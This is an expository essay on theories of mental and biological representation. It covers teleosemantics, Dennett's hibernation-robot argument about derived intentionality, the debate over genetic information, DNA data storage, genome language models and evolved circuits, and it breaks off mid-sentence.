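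That seems right, but this kind of indication can't be false. If a nearby magnet pulls the needle aside, the compass no longer indicates north at all. Dretske adds natural functions to his recipe so that a state can be supposed to indicate something even when it fails to.

### Producers and consumers

Millikan also relies on functions, but she pays more attention to whatever uses a signal. On her account, every representation stands between a producer, which sends it, and a consumer, which responds to it. Selection or learning has shaped the two to work together. When a beaver slaps its tail on the water, for example, other beavers dive for cover. To find out what the splash means, Millikan would proceed roughly as follows:

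1. Identify the consumer and its function. The consumers are the beavers that dive, and diving is for getting away from danger.
2. Look at the past occasions when ancestral beavers responded in this way and it helped them to survive.
3. Ask what the splash had to correspond to on those occasions for diving to help. The answer is danger at that place and time, so this is the content of the splash.

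Most splashes could be false alarms without changing this result. The signal only had to match real danger often enough for the beavers to benefit from responding to it. This is an advantage over Dretske's theory, which starts from indication. In his strict sense, a splash indicates danger only if it guarantees that danger is present.

A signal usually belongs to a system of related signals. When a honey bee returns to the hive, it performs a dance whose length and direction vary with the distance and direction of the nectar. One rule matches every possible dance to a location, so a dance can have content even if no bee has performed it before.

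Beavers that dive for no reason waste energy, and bees that follow a wrong dance find no nectar. The animals that use these signals are harmed by the errors, and what counts as an error depends on what the signal did for their ancestors. Neither is true of the coin tester. This is a good reason to think that the content of the animals' signals is not derived from anyone else's. It is still hard to say how exact that content is.

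### What is the frog's signal about?

A frog will snap at almost anything small, dark and moving, including a lead pellet tossed past it. The frog's visual system is the producer of the signal, and the mechanism that shoots out its tongue is the consumer. If the signal means "fly", the frog has misrepresented the pellet. If it means "something small, dark and moving", the signal is correct, even though the pellet may harm the frog.

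Fodor argues that natural selection can't determine which of these readings is correct. If the flies around a frog's pond are the only small, dark, moving things there, snapping at flies helps the frog exactly as much as snapping at small, dark, moving things.

A more serious difficulty arises even without this assumption, because selection favours whole chains of effects. Neander imagines a population of antelopes in which a new form of haemoglobin spreads. It takes up more oxygen, which lets the animals climb higher, which gives them richer pasture, which improves their health. Selection favoured the new haemoglobin for all of these effects, so which of them is it for? Similarly, the frog's visual system responds to moving specks, which helps the frog to catch them, which feeds it. The theorists who try to pick out one content from this chain disagree:

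| Proposed content | Proposed by | Frog snaps at a lead pellet | Frog snaps at a small, dark, edible beetle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frog food | Millikan | Error | Correct |
| Something small, dark and moving | Neander | Correct | Correct |
| Small, dark, moving frog food | Nicholas Agar | Error | Correct |
| A fly, roughly | Manolo Martínez | Error | Error |

For Millikan, the tongue mechanism is there to feed the frog, which it can do only if the signal corresponds to food. Neander looks instead at what produces the signal. A frog's eyes cannot detect whether something is nutritious, and selection cannot have favoured a sensitivity that no frog ever had. On her account, frogs are not mistaken about pellets, but they can still make other mistakes. For example, a frog with damage to the thalamus, a part of the brain, may try to catch an experimenter's hand or even its own legs.

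Paul Pietroski's story of the kimu is an argument against Millikan. The kimu are imaginary colour-blind creatures. A mutation gives some of them a brain state that red things trigger. They enjoy this state, so every morning they climb the nearest hill to see the red sunrise. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads for that reason alone. On Millikan's theory, the state means that no snorf are around and does not represent red. But if someone plants a red flag among a crowd of snorf, the kimu with the mutation will eagerly join them. These kimu may never have seen a snorf and might not recognise one.

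Millikan accepts the consequence and replies that what a state represents need not be what causes it. She thinks a tortoise's perception could represent something as food, although being nutritious is not a visible property. Neander's theory describes the kimu more naturally. It also fits how scientists study vision, since they usually assume that an animal first represents the surface features of things. The theory is less helpful for explaining why the frog's signal exists, because catching specks would be pointless if specks were not often food.

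Dennett thinks it is a mistake to search for a single answer. When the evidence supports more than one reading of what selection favoured, there is no further fact to discover. But he does not conclude that the most cautious reading is the best one. Many animals, from fish to human beings, have nerve circuits that respond to patterns with vertical symmetry. Valentino Braitenberg suggested that this is because, before there were churches and bridges, the main thing in nature that looked symmetrical in this way was another animal facing the viewer. Saying only that the circuit detects symmetry misses why it is useful. Its signal means something more like "someone is looking at you", though Dennett denies that there is an exact translation.

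For frogs, this is easy to accept. A frog has one signal for everything it might eat, and nothing in its behaviour distinguishes food from flies. A person can think about flies without thinking about food, and can stop wanting a dish after learning that it contains no meat. These differences should rule out many readings of a person's thoughts that remain possible for a frog's signal. In the case of Jones and the schmorse, Dennett and his opponents disagree about whether they rule out all readings but one.

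### A robot that guards a sleeper

The coin tester is so simple that its dependence on people may seem to tell us little about more complicated machines. Dennett therefore describes an artefact about as sophisticated as he can make it. Suppose you want to see the 25th century, and the only way is to lie unconscious in a hibernation capsule until 2401. The capsule needs energy and protection for over 400 years, and you cannot expect distant descendants to look after it. A fixed installation could not move out of the way if someone decided to build a freeway through it, so you build a giant robot that carries the capsule around.

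Since you will be asleep, the robot must make its own plans. It has to find energy, avoid danger and learn from its errors. It may meet other robots with similar missions, so it must be able to compete with them or form alliances. It can report on its internal states, and these reports are probably the best evidence of what the states mean. Some of its projects may take a century and turn out to be bad for you. Another robot might persuade it to give up its mission.

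Dennett uses the robot in an argument about people, which goes roughly as follows:

1. The robot exists to serve the sleeper's ends, although it makes its own plans and may come to neglect those ends.
2. If a thing exists because of a design process that serves another's ends, then it has only derived intentionality. This is supposed to be why the robot's plans and beliefs are not really its own.
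3. Human beings also exist because of such a process. Natural selection shaped them as what Richard Dawkins calls "survival machines" for their genes, although they make their own plans and may neglect their genes' interests.
4. Therefore, human beings have only derived intentionality too.

Anyone who finds the conclusion absurd can reject the second premise, but then the robot's origin is no reason to deny that it has the same kind of intentionality as people. Dennett accepts the conclusion. *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines?* (Nanay 2006) calls this strategy surprising, because most defenders of thinking machines deny that a machine's intentionality is derived.

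The second premise misstates Searle's view. He would deny that the robot thinks if it only ran a program, but not because somebody built it for a purpose. He allows that people could build an artificial brain that thinks, and presumably they could build one to guard a sleeper. The argument works better against Samuel's version of the replay view, which concludes that a machine's intentions are those of the people who gave it its goals, just because they gave it those goals.

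### Can a mindless process pass on meaning?

The third premise depends on comparing the sleeper to our genes. The sleeper wants to wake up in 2401, but genes want nothing and have no plans to pass on, whether or not they carry meaning in some other sense. *Defending Non-Derived Content* quotes Dennett admitting that this is an embarrassment. If genes have intentionality only in a manner of speaking, it is hard to see how ours could derive from theirs.

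Dennett answers that genes benefit from the design process but do not carry it out. The designer, so to speak, is natural selection, which favours features for particular reasons. It favoured hearts because they pump, not because of the sound they make, even though nothing in the process ever represented that reason. On his account, human intentionality derives from natural selection. In his 1993 reply, Dennett also argues that engineers differ from natural selection only in degree. Some work by habit and adopt whatever solution occurs to them, with no guarantee that they will think of the right one, while others have brilliant insights into the reasons for and against a design.

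Dennett may be right about foresight, but natural selection lacks even the thought of quarters that a dull engineer has when building a coin tester. On Oreffo's definition, a representation is derivative only if another representation helps to make it represent. Dennett says that natural selection contains no representation, so its products are not derivative in this sense, and derivation may begin with a person's thoughts. He comes close to conceding this when he writes that if anything has original intentionality, it is natural selection, since its intentionality comes from nothing earlier. It seems simpler to say that natural selection has no intentionality, because it represents nothing, and that some of its products do.

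Adams and Aizawa make a similar point by distinguishing what content a representation has from what gives it that content. *Why doesn't the derived/non-derived distinction matter?* (2011) quotes this distinction in answer to Menary. A thought and a written note can both have the content that the cat is hungry, but the note has it because of people's thoughts and conventions. Evolution may help give the thought its content without having any content of its own to pass on. *Defending Non-Derived Content* adds that even if people are born with some representations, these are not representations for the genes, because genes do not use them as a walker uses a map.

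Aizawa (2010), in *The Boundaries Still Stand*, warns that "derived" has several meanings. Suppose people agree that a row of *n* 1s stands for the number *n*, and a simple computer adds a 1 to a row of four. The computer has derived a representation of five in the sense that it has calculated one. But in the sense that matters here, the representation is derived because people had already agreed on what the rows would stand for. By this standard, human thought is not derived from evolution, because evolution involved no agreement about what thoughts would stand for.

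This reply defends the claim that human thought has original intentionality, but it also supports the same claim about the robot. The robot's engineers may have decided that a certain code would stand for a low battery, but they made no such decision about the states the robot forms in its third century, when it deals with things they never imagined. Aizawa accepts that machines could in principle have non-derived content, so the robot might have a good deal of it. Dennett wanted to show that people and machines could have the same kind of intentionality, and on this view they might both have the original kind.

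One part of Dennett's case still holds, whether or not we call the content of people's thoughts derived. The meaning of the coin tester's state changed although nothing inside the tester did. If history and surroundings also determine the content of thoughts, people may not be the final authority on what they are thinking.

### Nanay's objections from biology

Nanay doubts that evolution explains human intentionality the way a designer's work explains a machine's. His first objection draws on a dispute about whether selection can explain why organisms have the traits they have. Suppose an animal has two offspring, and only the daughter has a useful new mutation. Her brother dies, and she passes the mutation on to her own daughter. Sober says the granddaughter has the trait because her mother acquired it by mutation and she inherited it, and that her uncle's death has nothing to do with it.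 On this view, selection only removes animals and doesn't give the survivors their traits.

Neander replies that selection does help to explain traits when changes accumulate over many generations, and Nanay himself has defended a version of this reply for cases where resources are limited. Nanay argues that Dennett needs one of these replies to work, and that philosophers of biology disagree about the matter.

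Even if selection helps to explain human intentionality, that is not enough to make it derived. Nanay's shirt was white one day partly because he had avoided dripping coffee on it that morning, but nobody would say that its colour derived from his carefulness. He argues that the connection is much closer with artefacts. If somebody designs a corkscrew to open wine bottles, that fully explains why opening them is its function.

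A heart is different, because selection acted on the hearts of a person's ancestors and not on that person's own heart. To conclude that this heart is for pumping blood, we have to assume that it belongs to the same type as theirs. Nanay considers three ways to justify the assumption:

- **By function.** Hearts are the organs that are for pumping blood. This makes the explanation circular, since it takes for granted the function that it was meant to explain.
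- **By form.** Hearts have a certain shape and structure. But a fish's heart differs greatly from a mammal's, and a malformed heart is still a heart.
- **By descent.** Hearts develop from copies of the same genes. But an eagle's wing descends in this way from the foreleg of an ancient amphibian, and it is not a leg.

The third option would work better if only recent ancestors counted. Nanay objects that we can't say how recent they must be without looking at when the function changed, so the explanation is circular again.

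A biologist might be able to avoid this circle by following the eagle's forelimbs back through a fixed number of generations and asking what selection favoured them for in that period. The period would be somewhat arbitrary, and the method might give odd results for a limb whose use was just changing, but it would not assume what the limb is for. If Nanay's objection succeeded, it would also damage Millikan's and Neander's theories, because those theories also base what a part is for on what selection favoured in its ancestors.

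Nanay's claim about artefacts is also doubtful. The American manufacturer designed the coin tester to detect US quarters, but that is no longer its purpose in Panama. Nanay could count the franchise-holder as a second designer, but then "design" would include choosing an existing object for what it does, which is much closer to natural selection. His conclusion is also limited. He stresses that he has not shown that computers cannot think, and that we would have to look at how they work to find out.

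### Could the robot learn to mean something itself?

Dretske, unlike Dennett, thought that original and derived intentionality really differed, and that the robot could begin with the derived kind and acquire the original kind. In correspondence with Dennett, he accepted that people could make an artefact that acquired original intentionality, but not one that had it from the start. At first the robot's states would have only the functions its engineers had assigned them. As it responded to its surroundings and learned from the results, some of its states would acquire functions from its own history.

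A problem about bacteria had led Dretske to give learning this role. Some marine bacteria cannot tolerate oxygen. They contain tiny magnets that the earth's magnetic field pulls north and down, which leads the bacteria into sediment with little oxygen. If someone holds a bar magnet near them, they swim up and die. This looks like a natural mistake that doesn't depend on human purposes. But the magnets' function may be only to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, and in that case they worked correctly.

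Even if the bacteria could also detect the sediment by its darkness, their inner state might have the function of indicating "magnetic pull or reduced light", and it could still be correct when they swam the wrong way. Dretske's solution to this problem requires an animal that can keep learning new signs of the same thing. Suppose the robot first learns to find power stations by their hum, then by their lights, then by the cables that lead to them. No fixed list of signs covers everything that might trigger its "power station" state, so Dretske argues that the state's function must be to indicate power stations themselves.

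Fodor objected that this requires a sharp line between learning and using what one has learned. Suppose that in the robot's first week a waterfall sets off its "power station" state. That is part of its training, and it helps determine what the state will come to mean. If the same waterfall sets off the state ten years later, it is supposed to be an error. Fodor questioned whether anything marks the end of training. A robot that has to survive for four centuries should never stop learning, so it would be particularly hard to say when its training ended.

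The lack of a precise moment doesn't by itself defeat the account. There is no exact day on which a child has learned the word "dog", but a year or two later the child can use it wrongly. It is harder to explain why the early waterfall doesn't count towards the content. If it does, the state means "power station or waterfall", and the later response is not an error. Answering that the robot was trying to learn about power stations would presuppose the content that learning was supposed to explain. Slater also argues, in *Naturalizing Semantics*, that Dretske's appeal to learning fails to make misrepresentation possible.

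Joan's fox raised the same difficulty. Fodor made it well known as the disjunction problem, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*. His own solution doesn't rely on functions. If Fodor mistakes a cow for a horse, the cow makes him say "horse" only because the word is already connected with horses, whereas horses would make him say it even if cows never did. So, on his account, the word means horses. Dennett replies that this assumes what it should explain, because it doesn't show that the word means "horse" rather than "horse or other four-legged animal that looks like one". Slater also finds problems with Fodor's proposal.

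Dretske's theory also implies that no animal is born with beliefs or concepts, and he accepted this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this problematic because it seems to rule out error in senses that work without learning. By 1988 he appeared to have dropped learning as a general requirement for content, but he still required it for content that can explain behaviour.

Dennett asks why learning should have this privilege. Learning works by trial and error and keeps what succeeds, and so does natural selection. If trial and error within one lifetime can give a state its meaning, trial and error over many generations should be able to do so too. This is a strong reply, and it does not weaken Dretske's case for the robot, which would still acquire meanings that its engineers had not assigned.

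A newly hatched cuckoo rolls the other eggs out of the nest, which leaves it no rivals for its foster parents' attention. It surely has no idea what it gains by this. Dretske would say that the reason for this behaviour is not the cuckoo's own, because the bird did not learn it. Dennett thinks a reason can belong to a greater or lesser degree to the animal that acts on it. He puts the cuckoo near one end of the scale and a murderer who knows exactly what he is doing at the other.

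## Genetic sequences and the cells that read them

A newly hatched cuckoo rolls other eggs out of the nest without ever having seen another cuckoo do it, so it must have inherited whatever makes it do this. Biologists often say that the instructions are in its genes and that its cells read them. If this is literally true, some things had meaning billions of years before there were any minds. But a gene is a molecule, and everything that happens to it is chemistry, so "instructions" and "read" may be only metaphors.

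### How a cell makes a protein

DNA is a long molecule with two strands, each of them a chain of four kinds of unit called bases: A, C, G and T. A on one strand always pairs with T on the other, and C with G. Proteins are also chains, but their units are amino acids, of which there are 20 standard kinds. A cell uses the order of the bases to put the amino acids in order:

1. An enzyme moves along one strand of a gene and builds a matching strand of RNA, a similar molecule that has U in place of T. In animals and plants, the cell then cuts some stretches out of the RNA and moves the rest out of the nucleus.
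2. A large molecular machine called a ribosome takes the RNA three bases at a time. Each group of three is a codon. Small molecules called transfer RNAs serve as adaptors, because one end of each pairs with a particular codon and the other end carries a particular amino acid.
3. The ribosome adds the amino acid to the growing chain and moves on to the next codon, until it reaches one that means "stop".

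Of the 64 possible codons, three mean "stop" and the other 61 stand for amino acids, so most amino acids have more than one codon.

The table shows 12 bases, with and without a well-known mutation, from near the start of a human gene for part of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood.

| | Codon 1 | Codon 2 | Codon 3 | Codon 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual DNA | ACT | CCT | GAG | GAG |
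| RNA copy | ACU | CCU | GAG | GAG |
| Amino acids | threonine | proline | glutamic acid | glutamic acid |
| DNA with one letter changed | ACT | CCT | G**T**G | GAG |
| RNA copy | ACU | CCU | GUG | GAG |
| Amino acids | threonine | proline | valine | glutamic acid |

People who inherit the changed version from both parents have sickle-cell disease, in which red blood cells become stiff and curved and can block small blood vessels. People who inherit it from only one parent are usually healthy and have some protection against severe malaria. If the same codon had changed to GAA instead, the protein would have stayed the same, because GAA also stands for glutamic acid. A change to TAG, which means "stop", would have ended the chain there.

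The adaptors determine which amino acid goes with which codon. In 1962 François Chapeville and colleagues chemically turned the amino acid cysteine into alanine while it was attached to its transfer RNA. Ribosomes then put alanine where cysteine belonged. With different adaptors, GAG could stand for something else, and some microbes use slightly different codes.

For this reason, the biologist John Maynard Smith (2000), in *The Concept of Information in Biology*, calls the code symbolic. CAC stands for the amino acid histidine, but he sees no chemical reason why it should not stand for glycine. The philosopher Paul Griffiths (2001), in *Genetic Information*, adds, however, that some of the pairings very probably began as direct chemical attractions between early RNAs and amino acids. Even so, a modern ribosome depends on the adaptors.

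### In what sense is this reading?

A ribosome reads in the weakest sense, decoding by rule as Ellis's translation program did.

The stronger sense of reading also requires openness to correction, and cells do correct their DNA. When a cell copies a strand, enzymes check each new base against the old strand and replace it if the two don't pair. Maynard Smith says he found it hard to describe this "proofreading" without using the words "rule" and "correct". But proofreading only makes the copy match the original, so a cell with the sickle-cell mutation copies it as accurately as the rest of its DNA. The walker who finds a bridge missing and crosses it off the map is instead checking the map against the town it describes.

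In an interview for Closer To Truth's *What Is Biological Information?*, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith suggests asking whether any given biological process includes something like reading and something like an alphabet. Protein synthesis includes both. This leaves open whether the genetic sequence is about anything, and if so, whether it is about amino acids, red blood cells or malaria.

### Information that cannot be wrong

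In one sense, genes obviously carry information. One thing carries information about another, in this sense, if it makes the other more likely than it would otherwise be:

P(outcome | sign) > P(outcome)

The sickle-cell mutation makes curved blood cells more likely, so it carries information about them. But causes other than genes carry information in the same way. Maynard Smith points out that poor nutrition carries information about a baby's growth, since a malnourished baby will be underweight. Griffiths's example is the temperature of a crocodile's nest, which carries information about the sex of the young because intermediate temperatures produce males and extreme ones produce females.

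Which cause counts as the source of the information also depends on the investigator. Television stations used to broadcast an unchanging picture, called a test card, so that engineers could use the image on a screen to check the equipment. Similarly, if a group of crocodile eggs all had the same genes, the sex of the young would indicate how warm each nest had been.

This kind of information is too common, and by definition too reliable, to be what biologists mean by genetic instructions. Artiga (2024) explains in *Biological Information* that it runs in both directions, so if an alarm call carries information about a snake, the snake carries information about the call. It also can't be false. And a gene often correlates best with an outcome that nobody would call its message. Most acorns rot, so an acorn's genes are a better sign of rotting than of growing into an oak. Griffiths mentions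 thalidomide, a drug that stunted the limbs of many babies whose mothers took it during pregnancy. Human genes lead to stunted limbs when the drug is present, but no one says that they contain an instruction for this. People who talk about genetic instructions therefore seem to mean content that development can fail to carry out.

### Maynard Smith: selection in place of a sender

Maynard Smith accepts that correlation cannot distinguish genes from nutrition, but argues that genes also carry information in a richer sense. A dark cloud and a weather forecast can both indicate rain, but only the forecast takes the form it does because of what it conveys. He thinks a gene is like the forecast in that it has its sequence because, in the past, that sequence led to a protein that helped organisms survive.

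Critics had objected that a cell contains nobody to put a message into code. Maynard Smith answers that natural selection does the coding. He argues for this using Fox and Geese, a board game in which four geese try to corner a fox. Suppose an engineer writes a string of 0s and 1s that determines how the geese move. Most people would accept that the string contains the engineer's instructions. Now suppose the engineer instead starts with random strings, keeps those that produce the best play, copies them with random changes and repeats the process. The resulting string may be indistinguishable from one that an engineer wrote. Maynard Smith concludes that it also contains information, which selection has put there.

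The likeness between the two strings does not establish this conclusion. The ant's trail in the sand is also indistinguishable from a deliberate caricature of Churchill, but it depicts nothing. The comparison with the forecast is a better argument, because the successful string has its form for a reason, while the trail resembles Churchill by coincidence. But a heart also has its form because of what it does, without being about anything.

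To exclude hearts, Maynard Smith adds a further condition that a signal must have a receiver that evolved to respond to it. A gene called *eyeless* helps mice develop eyes. When researchers activated the mouse gene in the developing leg of a fruit fly, the leg grew a fly's eye, not a mouse's. In his view, the gene signals "make an eye here", but only because the fly's other genes have evolved to respond to it. An enzyme that digests sugar has no such receiver, so he denies that it carries information, although selection shaped it too. He thinks misrepresentation is possible where both the signal and its receiver have evolved.

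This resembles Millikan's account of the beaver's splash. It also has the problem that Neander's antelope example illustrates, since the sickle-cell mutation could be about a protein, red blood cells or resistance to malaria.

### Godfrey-Smith: only the order of the amino acids

Godfrey-Smith (2000), in *On the Theoretical Role of "Genetic Coding"*, argues for a much more limited answer, that a gene codes only for the order of amino acids in a protein and not for later effects, including the shape into which the protein folds. The usual haemoglobin gene codes for glutamic acid at a certain position, and the mutated one codes for valine there. Neither codes for the shape of a blood cell or for resistance to malaria.

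He compares this to ordering a pizza. Even if a customer knows that ordering an extra-large pizza always makes the delivery late, the customer hasn't ordered a late delivery. The effects of a message, even predictable ones, need not be part of its content.

Godfrey-Smith thinks the idea of a genetic code is useful because it solved a problem. Biologists knew that cells make proteins by joining amino acids in a particular order, but not what determined the order. If other proteins determined it, something would have to order the amino acids in those proteins too. The answer was that a different kind of molecule determines the order, and its parts correspond to amino acids by a largely arbitrary rule. This explanation doesn't refer to evolution, and he holds that genes would code for proteins in this sense whatever their history.

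He imagines genes made of protein to show how little else depends on the code. Some biologists seriously considered this possibility before they knew the role of DNA. The nucleus would contain a stretched-out sample of every protein the cell needed, and connector molecules would copy each sample by matching every amino acid with another of the same kind. Animals could develop, inherit traits and evolve much as they do now, without a code. He argues that if protein genes would have no special power to specify a whole animal, making genes of DNA instead doesn't give them that power.

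The thought experiment shows that embryos could develop without a code, but not quite that they could develop without representations, because a sample can represent too. Goodman's example was a tailor's swatch, a piece of cloth that stands for the cloth on the roll because of how tailors and customers use it. In a related reply, Maynard Smith agrees that the imagined world has no code, but thinks the notion of genetic information would be just as relevant there, since selection would still have shaped the samples.

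### Griffiths: genes are not the only candidates

Griffiths accepts the genetic code but rejects the wider claim that development is the expression of information in the genes. He argues that any defensible definition of developmental information applies to other causes of development as well as to genes, a view he calls the parity thesis. A definition based on correlation covers all of these causes, and one that requires a history of selection covers fewer but still many.

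For example, chemical groups that attach to DNA can switch genes off, and parents can pass on the pattern of these groups. Some aphids inherit microbes that make chemicals the aphids need for a growth spurt. Certain finches lay their eggs in the nests of the species that raised them, so their chicks have the same hosts. Selection could have shaped all these arrangements. The young finch even has an evolved receiver, as Maynard Smith requires, since selection has shaped how it responds to its foster parents.

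A defender of genes might answer that genes can vary far more than these other causes. Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry argued that only genes and human culture have "unlimited heredity", because their parts can combine in endless ways. Griffiths replies that these combinations make a difference only if the rest of the cell responds differently to them. If cells responded to almost every sequence in the same way, genes would have few possible effects however long they were. This is a fair point about where the capacity for varied effects lies, but DNA is still much more like a written language than a nest is, because its parts can be combined.

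His other objection is more damaging to Maynard Smith. The codon CCC stands for proline even in a stretch of DNA that has never done anything, or where an engineer inserted it thinking it stood for leucine. The ribosome would add proline to the chain regardless of selection or the engineer's intention. So selection doesn't explain the code, though it may explain other things about genes.

Artiga reports that Griffiths has since rejected strong versions of the parity thesis and accepts that DNA and RNA play a distinctive part as templates for proteins. But Griffiths raised another problem for theories based on selection. Suppose one baby inherits the sickle-cell mutation from a long line of ancestors, and another gets it from a new copying error. The same three letters have the same effects in both babies. On these theories, only the first baby's gene has content, so that content seems irrelevant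 to how either baby develops.

### Shea: what an ostrich inherits about the ground

In *Inherited Representations are Read in Development* (2013), the philosopher Nicholas Shea tries to show that selected content does help to explain development. Skin normally forms a callus where something rubs it. But ostriches hatch with calluses in two places that will later touch the ground, before anything has rubbed them. Shea asks how the embryo comes to match surroundings it hasn't yet encountered.

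His answer, simplified, is as follows:

1. At some point, a genetic variant made ostriches hatch with calluses in these places.
2. The variant spread because the skin there does in fact rub against the ground. As a result, having the variant came to correlate with this fact.
3. The processes of development have the function of responding to selected variants by producing the traits for which selection favoured them.
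4. Producing calluses in these places is useful only if the skin there will rub against the ground. The variant therefore represents that it will, and also carries the instruction to grow calluses there.

Both contents allow for error. If a disease prevents the calluses from forming, the chick has not carried out the instruction. If ostriches changed so that the skin no longer touched the ground, the variant would represent something false. Shea (2012), in *New thinking, innateness and inherited representation*, describes a gene for a trait that is useful only in warm places. If the climate turns cold, the gene still represents that it is warm, and the animal develops a trait unsuited to the cold. By the same reasoning, the sickle-cell mutation might represent that malaria is common. That would be false for someone whose family had moved from West Africa to Chicago, even if their cells had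 copied and translated every letter correctly.

Shea uses "reading" for any case in which a system has the function of reacting to something because of the information it carries. He says he does not mean that the embryo interprets or understands anything. He argues mainly by comparison with water fleas, which grow defensive armour if they detect chemical traces of predators. Few people object to saying that the flea uses information from the water. The ostrich embryo also produces a trait in response to a sign that the trait will be useful, but the sign is in its DNA.

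Shea also cites models in which a developing organism can rely on an environmental cue, a genetic one or a mixture of the two. In these models, organisms evolve to give more weight to whichever cue is more reliable, and sometimes to use a mixture. He accepts that biologists could describe all this without mentioning representation, but argues that they would miss the pattern.

This account answers the parity thesis without treating genes as unique. In *Developmental Systems Theory Formulated as a Claim about Inherited Representations* (2011), Shea holds that some non-genetic factors share the special role of genes and others do not. To qualify, a system must have the function of passing traits down the generations. Human imitation might meet this condition. A nutrient that ostriches have always needed for healthy skin does not, because ostrich development never evolved to respond differently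 to its presence and absence.

*Are Genetic Representations Read in Development?* argues against Shea that no reading occurs in development. Some resistance to Shea's view is understandable, because the supposed reader is the whole process by which the embryo grows rather than a particular part of it. The comparison with the flea is also imperfect, because a flea may or may not encounter the chemical and reacts accordingly, whereas an ostrich has only one set of genes and no opportunity to check it.

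An ostrich whose skin never touched the ground could not remove the genetic variant for calluses from its DNA. The variant would disappear, if at all, because birds without it left more offspring. So the variant's content guides the growth of an individual, but selection corrects it only in the population, whereas a walker can correct a map while using it. Still, if Shea's theory is right, the variant's content is no more derived than that of the beaver's splash.

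### A book and a misquotation

People can also write in DNA. In 2012 the geneticist George Church and colleagues used it to store a draft of a book of about 53,400 words, 11 images and a JavaScript program. *Books and JavaScript Stored in DNA Molecules* (Heaven, 2012) puts the total at 5.27 million bits. According to the Wyss Institute's *Writing the Book in DNA*, that is about as much as an old 5¼-inch floppy disk could hold, but at a density of 5.5 million billion bits per cubic millimetre.

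Each base stored one bit. A or C stood for 0, and G or T for 1, so the team could write 0110 as AGTC or as CTGA. They divided the text among 54,898 strands of 159 bases each. In each strand, 96 bases held data, 19 gave the strand's position in the text, and the remaining 44 helped machines copy and read it. The strands were never part of a living thing. A sequencing machine determined the order of the bases, and a computer used the position numbers to reassemble the book.

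Church's team used AGT to stand for 011, but a ribosome would translate it as the amino acid serine. The molecule is the same under both readings, as the voltages are in the gate that can be AND or OR. Here, though, 011 is clearly the right reading, because Church and his colleagues wrote the strands according to their own table and no ribosome ever used them.

Craig Venter's team had already put text inside a living cell. In 2010 they built the entire genome of a bacterium from synthetic DNA and transferred it to a cell of a related species, which then grew and divided under the new genome's control. The genome included a "watermark" that Heaven gives as 7,920 bits. The team used their own table of triplets for letters to write contributors' names, an email address and some quotations. They misquoted the physicist Richard Feynman as saying "What I cannot build, I cannot understand". He had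 written "What I cannot create, I do not understand".

The bacteria copied the misquotation every time they divided. The enzymes that copy DNA match each base with its partner, whatever the sequence is, so they copy a quotation the same way they copy a gene. To make a protein from a sequence, a cell also needs signals that mark where to start, and the team had put the text where it would not disrupt the genes. Even if a cell had translated part of the text, the ribosome would have followed the genetic code, not the team's table, and made a chain of amino acids unrelated to Feynman's words.

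Copying a sequence is therefore not enough to make a cell its reader. Nor is it enough that a ribosome could translate the sequence, as Griffiths's example of CCC in useless DNA shows. The watermark is about whatever the people who wrote it meant, and it was wrong by the standard of people who care what Feynman wrote. The error did not harm the bacteria, and a copying error that happened to correct the quotation would not have helped them. But a change to a gene that the bacteria need could kill them.

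Bacteria that make human insulin are a harder case. Drug companies give them a gene for it, which they translate in the ordinary way, but they have no use for insulin. On Godfrey-Smith's view, the gene codes for insulin in a bacterium just as it does in a person. Whatever the history of the sequence, its purpose in the factory comes from the company, and an error in it matters to people with diabetes. The vending machine in Panama was also put to a new use while its mechanism stayed the same.

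### Models that predict the next base

Errors in the watermark do no harm, so they can build up over many generations. Errors in an important gene tend to disappear because the organisms that have them leave fewer descendants. A computer can therefore work out a good deal about which letters matter just by comparing many genomes.

Evo 2, which the Arc Institute and its partners released in February 2025, works on this principle. It resembles a language model, but its developers trained it to predict the next base in DNA. The training data contained more than nine trillion bases from all the main branches of life. To assess a mutation, researchers compare how probable the model finds the sequence with and without it:

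score = log P(changed sequence) − log P(original sequence)

A strongly negative score means that the change would be unusual in the genomes Evo 2 was trained on, which often suggests that it would be harmful. According to the Arc Institute, the model was over 90% accurate at distinguishing harmless from potentially harmful mutations in BRCA1, a gene that affects the risk of breast cancer. The model's scores also reflect the genetic code, although nobody gave it a table of codons. Changes that alter an amino acid generally lower the score more than changes that do not.

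This is a little like deciphering an unknown script, and it suggests that much of the pattern is in the sequences themselves, whoever looks for it. But Evo 2 uses DNA very differently from a cell. It makes no proteins and relies on statistics from the genomes it was trained on. For safety reasons, its developers left viruses that infect animals and plants out of the training data, and the model does poorly on them. A human cell needs no such statistics to translate the genes of a virus that neither it nor its ancestors have encountered, because it has ribosomes and adaptors.

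The score also leaves out much of what Shea means by content. Whether the sickle-cell mutation does more harm than good depends partly on whether there is malaria nearby, so a single score for the sequence cannot be right for both West Africa and Chicago. AlphaGenome, which Google DeepMind announced in June 2025, comes closer to what cells do because it was trained on laboratory measurements of how cells use their DNA. It can predict, for instance, how a mutation will change the amount of RNA a cell makes from a gene. But it only predicts what a cell will do with a sequence and does not use the sequence to build anything.

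In September 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University used versions of Evo to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, starting from the well-known virus ΦX174. They made about 300 of the designs and put them into bacteria, which built working viruses from 16 of them. No person chose the particular sequences, but the researchers chose the goal and the standard by which a design counted as a failure.

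Godfrey-Smith and Shea disagree about what the new sequences meant at that moment. For Godfrey-Smith, a new gene codes for its protein as soon as there is a cell that can translate it. For Shea, a variant that has just appeared represents nothing yet, even if it works, because selection has not had time to favour it. Whichever theory is right, the bacteria translated the new genes, and the resulting viruses killed them.

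## Circuits that were evolved instead of designed

Maynard Smith only imagined an engineer who breeds strings of 0s and 1s until they play a game well, but people have made electronic circuits in much the same way. A circuit made this way has a job, but nobody worked out how it should do that job.

### Two tones and a hundred cells

*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes the first circuit evolved directly on a reconfigurable chip. The chip is a grid of small cells, each of which can act as any two-input logic gate. Adrian Thompson used a corner of 10 by 10 cells. A string of 1,800 bits sets what these cells do and how they connect to their neighbours, so loading a new string turns the corner into a different circuit.

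The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by putting out a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. A circuit with a clock could do this easily by timing the waves, but Thompson supplied neither a clock nor any parts outside the chip. Each cell reacts in less than five billionths of a second, while a single wave of even the higher tone lasts more than 20,000 times as long. Many people thought the task was impossible.

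The procedure was as follows:

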